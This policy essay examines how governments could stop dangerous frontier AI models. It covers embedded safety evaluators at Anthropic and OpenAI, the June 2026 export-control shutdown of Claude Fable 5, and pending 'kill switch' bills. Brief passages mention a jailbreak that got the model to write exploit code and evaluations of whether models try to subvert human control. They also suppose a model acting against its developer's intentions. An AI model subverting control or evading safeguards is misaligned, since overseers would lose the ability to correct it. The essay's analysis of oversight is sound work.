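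For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried examining whole companies instead of single models. Four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to his own proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors governments place in banks. Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, describes three levels of access, with only METR at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at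 the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). The arrangements differ considerably.

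| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
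| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides on any request for more access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models during training to find and fix faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI projects are also short. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December and states that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no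 standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a public authority, this may be the most serious omission. METR's assignment at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

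### Who can redact or delay the findings

Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

OpenAI keeps more control. It sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these are the models that outsiders know least about. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms do not provide for a copy to go to a public authority. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally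 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both groups can say publicly when the restrictions have affected their conclusions.

OpenAI's September principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often give software companies such time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But an authority that waits for the public report will learn about the danger after the company does, and perhaps too late to intervene.

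The effect of redaction is clearest in METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the October terms and gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

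Leaks are a real concern, even when a trusted outsider holds the secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, at one point trying to reach internal data through an endpoint left open by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government office with the same information would be an even more attractive target. Still, the risk of leaks is a better argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a well-protected regulator.

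### What public evaluators can afford

Governments have much less money for this work than the companies they would be judging. In July 2026 Rasser put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, or roughly $12 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to be adequately equipped, seven times as much. Other proposals suggest $100 million.

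The UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times as much funding as CAISI. Winter and Bullock call it world-leading, and report that British governments have made recruiting researchers from frontier companies one of the institute's official performance targets. Such recruitment is difficult everywhere because private salaries can be orders of magnitude higher than public ones. It is even harder for the European AI Office, which is under political pressure to hire proportionally from all the member states.

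METR, a charity, raised commitments of around $71 million from private donors in the six months to August 2026, more than twice what CAISI had received since 2024. It may well be the best-funded independent evaluator in the United States.

METR's Anthropic study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work to answer a single group of questions about one company. If CAISI's 30 staff each worked 46 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could complete about 50 such studies a year. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that all of them are as skilled as METR's researchers, but it suggests that a small agency could learn a lot if companies had to let it in. CAISI currently relies on voluntary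 agreements, which focus largely on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

Even with more staff and access, officials will sometimes have to make decisions using estimates with a wide range. For example, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

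### The White House accord and the secret framework

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

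Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. An authority can call an internal safety team in an emergency, but the team's members still work for the company.

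Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, sees a more basic problem than the timetable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against accepted rules, but auditors of AI risk have to rely on judgement, so Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself. METR's experience supports this. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts, who might have interpreted the evidence differently, never saw it.

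The government's arrangements are also hard to examine. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop classified tests and a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reasons to hide the details of some tests, such as those for biological weapons knowledge, because publishing them would help people cheat or do harm. It is harder to justify hiding which companies take part or what happens when a model fails. Without that information, Congress and the public cannot tell how well the country can detect a dangerous model.

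### Whether invited evaluators can support an order to stop

All the embedded evaluators are there because a company invited them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

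Some security auditors share the objection about size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," one of them said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Companies could reduce that problem by admitting more evaluators. Revocable access is more troubling for a right to intervene, because a company has the most reason to revoke it when the findings might lead to an order against the company. Revoking access abruptly would at least be a warning sign, but that is much weaker than evidence from inside.

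The reply is that governments have no alternative to relying on the companies. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the talent gap would take a long time to close. He also said that companies published most of their research until about five years ago and now release very little. A government that insisted on training its own experts first would be years behind companies that can finish several new models in a few months.

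Without an invited evaluator, a government may also end up relying on a developer's competitor rather than a neutral official. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came after Amazon, which also develops AI models, privately told a cabinet secretary about a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Rasser says no one independently validated the claim. METR's judgement, despite its social ties, would surely have been a better basis for a decision than a competitor's unchecked report.

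Both sides are partly right, because raising an alarm and justifying an order require different evidence. Invited evaluators can already help raise an alarm. Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published conclusions that were uncomfortable for the company, which could not prevent their publication. To justify an order that the developer will fight, officials need evidence that they can examine themselves and that the developer cannot withhold. A law could provide this without replacing the experts if it gave accredited evaluators a right of entry and gave a government office their unredacted reports. Rasser proposes something close to this, with several competing evaluators under a public agency. Winter and Bullock note that even the leading proposals for private regulation of AI keep a competent government office to supervise the private regulators. A government office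 would still need enough skilled people to understand the evaluators' reports.

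## Acting under existing law: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline without such a process. It acted on a finding by one of the developer's competitors and relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The case is the best evidence so far of how much a government can do to a frontier model without new legislation.

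### From voluntary review to shutdown

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary review of frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

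Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added the disclaimer. The administration gave up little with the disclaimer, because it could not have imposed licensing without support from a statute, as another Just Security article pointed out. But a separate clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

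Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

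Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

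Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using both. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. By midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

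R Street explains why a narrower cut-off was impractical. Customers opened accounts with little more than an email address, and nobody asked for their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because a cheap and common tool can disguise a user's location and because the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers abroad.

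More notice might have allowed a narrower cut-off. While the models were offline, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumes that the company was trying to comply with the order. If Anthropic now checks nationality, American customers might keep their access under a similar order.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly 19 days after withdrawing it.

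By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's final letter listed Anthropic's further commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 within approved US organisations.

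### Two accounts of the danger

The government did not publish its reasons. The fullest account from its side came from David Sacks, who had by then left the White House. As summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

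Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company later tested weaker models on the same task. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

That comparison is the most important technical evidence in the case, and it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Anthropic's first public statement mentioned only that the model had found minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company did not mention the exploit code until 18 days later.

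Outside experts mostly sided with the company. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, it is hard to see why the model had to be withdrawn that evening.

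Nearly everything known in the first days was second-hand, often from people with a stake in the dispute, as Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out. Outsiders could not check several facts that matter for judging the order:

- What exactly Amazon found, and whether anyone independent confirmed it before Lutnick signed the letter.
- What officials asked Anthropic to do beforehand, and whether it had a fair chance to do it.
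- Whether the jailbreak was the real reason. One report, from a single source, suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says officials never raised this.
- Whether hostility towards Anthropic played a part. The company was then suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply chain risk, which a judge ruled illegal in August, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

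Even with all the facts, people could disagree about the order, because they may use different tests of danger. Hoefer describes two: one is whether a model adds much to what an attacker can already do with other tools, and the other is only whether the model has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer gives the second test more credit than its critics do, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late. The second test is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

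On the public facts, the order is hard to defend under either test. If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing, so the order fails the first test. It might pass the second, but then an order against GPT-5.5 would pass too, and the government took no action against that model.

The best case for the government is probably that Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with added safeguards. A small weakness in the safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one, which would have given the public access to a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who feared this was about to happen had a reason to act quickly, but they would still have needed some evidence that the small weakness was likely to lead to a large one.

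Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion applies Hoefer's added-risk test, which favours a company whose competitors have similar models. Still, officials could have used such a scale to explain why this jailbreak called for a shutdown.

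### The export control machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to restrict exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS can require a company to get a licence before exporting any of these.

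The "deemed export" rule extends these controls to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, showing restricted chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California counts as exporting them to China. Permanent residents of the United States are not considered foreign persons. This rule is why an export order could affect Anthropic's own researchers.

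Regulators in the United States usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. BIS can skip these steps by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement starts immediately. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, including sales by Nvidia. Those letters normally concern particular customers, and the breadth of the June letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

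Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule for items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

The second ground fits the order poorly. A risk that Chinese military intelligence might use Fable 5 could justify a ban on users in China, and perhaps on others likely to pass it on, but it does not obviously justify a ban on a Canadian law firm. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The first ground is not limited to particular countries, but it applies only to technology that is going abroad or to a foreign person,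 so its usefulness depends on whether a person who uses a hosted model receives any technology.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control: the weights, particular answers, and any use of the model.

Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

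Particular answers are a harder case. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that is itself under export control, the answer might count as information needed to develop a controlled item, and the user would plainly have received it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and mentioned no category of answer. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no controlled item for which the models were necessary. The theory could support a ban on certain kinds of help, which is close to what Anthropic's safeguards were already supposed to enforce, but it would hardly justify banning a foreign teacher from using the model to plan lessons.

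That leaves any use of the model, which is what the order actually restricted. The case against treating use as an export has several parts:

- A user sends a question over the internet and gets a reply. At no point does the user see the weights, the design or the source code.
- BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release of technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release either.
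- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on the BIS website in June.
- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. There would be little need for it if BIS already had that power.

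The last of these is the weakest, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The others are strong, and the advisory opinions are particularly awkward for BIS, which would have to explain why it had changed its position.

The government's best reply is that enough access to a model amounts to release, because it lets a competitor copy the technology through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers extract its models' abilities in this way. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code.

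The comparison with object code is good but not decisive, because working backwards from object code is slow and inefficient, whereas distillation seems to have worked well enough for Anthropic to complain about it repeatedly. A stronger answer may be that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of distillation could therefore justify limits on heavy or suspicious use by foreign customers, but hardly a ban on someone asking a single question.

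The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. The argument would have been uncomfortable for the company because it would also have wanted to say that its users never received the software. The government had a respectable case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights but a weak one for cutting off foreign customers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing before the letter became public and thought it far from clear that remote use was an export.

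### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

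Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they let the executive branch claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument and describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs.

The argument would have had some force, because Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and Congress had never clearly authorised anyone to decide who may use an AI model. The government could have answered that Congress did clearly authorise controls on emerging technology, that courts usually defer more to the executive on national security, and that this order covered only two models from one company. A court might have avoided the doctrine by finding that access to a model is not an export.

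No court decided these issues. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the order in court, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also get faster and better results by negotiating.

This makes the order's legality less of a restraint than it might seem. A developer losing customers every day has a strong reason to settle, particularly if it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. If the government then lifts the order before a judge rules, as it did here, it can use the same doubtful power again, and the next developer would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic did.

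### Other powers the government could have tried

Several other US laws could restrict an AI model or its users, but none provides a general power to stop one.

| Power | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A public export control on certain models | Transfers of weights abroad or to foreign employees, by any developer | Use of hosted models, unless access counts as an export |
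| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with particular foreign countries, companies or people | Use by Americans, and possibly anything that counts as information |
| Rules on foreign information technology | Risky AI services from foreign adversaries | Models from American developers |
| Defense Production Act | Work that competes with defence orders for scarce resources | A dangerous model as such |
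| Computer crime law | People who use AI to break into computers | The model they used |

A public export control would be the most orderly of these. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a temporary control on all models that have them. This would have treated Anthropic and its competitors alike. The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later.

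The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president restrict foreign dealings after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. In some ways it reaches further than export law. US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so the government could probably bar American companies from serving named countries or groups. But the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A related order from 2019 deals with foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. The Harvard essay points out that this order was designed for imports, so it might work against a Chinese chatbot but is poorly suited to Fable 5.

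The Defense Production Act of 1950, a response to the Korean War, lets the president direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence and require companies to fill defence orders first. The president can also use it to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests. A determined administration might try to commandeer a developer's chips for defence work to deprive a training run of computing power. That would be a roundabout way to stop a dangerous model, and the developer would have good grounds to challenge it.

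None of these powers can recall an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Free speech law may limit the government further. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) observes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

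Export law is also limited because it restricts only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that could verify nationality might comply fully while still serving every American customer, including criminals. Export law would be even less use if a model began to act against its developer's intentions while an American company was training it or using it internally with American staff, because the licence requirement would not apply to them.

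### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it limited the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

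Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought this answered the question people had been asking since 12 June of whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a policy for the whole industry. Critics on the right and left agreed that a de facto licensing system now existed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same argument but accepted that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

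The events of that summer support their view. A company with a finished product waited for officials to approve its release after seeing them shut down a competitor. HSF Kramer also thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary review. That threat may close one gap in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explanation of the executive order for members of Congress, had warned that a voluntary review would miss models if major developers declined to take part.

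But fear can also reduce what the government learns. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. A developer that fears this can join a voluntary scheme and still share as little as possible.

It is less clear that the United States has had a lasting system since then. Two interventions in one month are weak evidence of one, and only Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. The unpublished framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August, leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so any licensing would not cover the models that are hardest to withdraw later. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents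 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

An ordinary licensing system would also give applicants some protection. A company seeking approval for a new drug can read the requirements in advance and gets a decision it can appeal. OpenAI had to wait for permission without any published criteria, deadline or route of appeal. In Conner's example of how officials could abuse this, they secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election, giving it better AI than its opponent.

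### A fast stop and an improvised process

The June order was impressively fast. Within about three days of the model's release, officials heard about the jailbreak, assessed it and removed the model from public use, and the last step took less than seven hours. This is strong evidence that a government can stop a hosted model quickly when one company controls every server connection and is willing to obey. We can infer little from it about harder emergencies, such as a model that has copied itself elsewhere or a developer that refuses.

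The order was fast but imprecise. A new classifier aimed at one technique finally resolved the dispute. If Sacks is right, officials had asked for a fix at the start and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. But the power Lutnick had found let him require licences, and he had no clear legal means of ordering a repair while the rest of the service continued. Rasser argues that a narrow jailbreak should lead to a required patch and closer monitoring. In June officials got something similar through private bargaining, while customers uninvolved in the dispute went without the model.

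Government staff at CAISI could have checked Amazon's claim, because they had already examined frontier models with their safeguards removed. Hoefer argues that the government lacked a published standard specifying which test results would lead to which restrictions. The private settlement did not supply one. BIS often explains new restrictions publicly, but the Atlantic Council notes that this agreement left no clear guidance for the next company.

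Another case is likely. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent. Anthropic also expects people to find more jailbreaks in Fable 5. A developer that learns of a jailbreak still has no public rule for predicting whether the government will ask for a patch or send another letter.

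## Writing a purpose-built power into law

Congress could pass a statute that sets out when the government may stop a model and when it may only demand a repair, so that developers, officials and courts know in advance. The drafters would have to decide who gives the order, which systems it covers, what triggers it, who has to prove what, which remedies are available, how long the order lasts and who reviews it.

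Politicians usually call this power a "kill switch", a term borrowed from engineering. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives industrial examples of safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers can agree on the pressure at which a tank becomes dangerous, but no comparable measure has been agreed for AI models. Much of the difficulty is deciding how officials should act without one.

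### The bills and their prospects

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 set out an emergency power in detail: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The first is aimed at AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The second is much longer and is about safety plans, audits and incident reports, with an emergency power near the end. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

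*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
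| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security can restrict it or shut it down after an incident | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Commerce can suspend its development, release or internal use | In two House committees since July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | The government can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Trahan outlined it in November; no Republican sponsor |
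| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | The developer needs approval before releasing it | Newly introduced; no Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Commerce can block its release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The National Security Agency reviews it before release | In two House committees since November |

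None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. In January he also becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, which will help him if he has to try again. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that a wider package of AI bills could reach a vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

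Democrats take control of both houses in January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need around 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A new power therefore probably needs either Trump's agreement or a serious incident that changes many Republicans' minds.

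The bills also differ over what states may do. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. California's SB 53 mainly requires plans and reports, so the state would lose sources of information rather than a power to stop a model. None of the three newer proposals overrides stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place seems wise while federal officials have so little experience, because a state rule can reveal a problem that Congress missed.

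### Who gives the order

The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian computer networks. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their consent. The original FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but may overrule that official.

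CISA already deals with cyberattacks on hospitals, water systems and power grids, so it should be better able to judge what a shutdown would break. CAISI, the government's testing body within Commerce, knows more about the models. Capacity is a worry at both. In November, Gottheimer was still urging Congress to give CISA enough staff, technology and money for its existing work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

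Both bills give the final decision to one political appointee, as the export control law did in June. One person can decide quickly, which matters in an emergency. But neither bill requires anyone with technical expertise to agree that the danger is real, even after the emergency has passed. Under Rasser's proposal, a new security agency could impose a temporary order on its own judgement, but the restriction would lapse unless an independent evaluator confirmed the agency's finding. This would keep most of the speed of a single decision-maker while limiting one official's mistake to a few weeks.

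### Which developers and models the law covers

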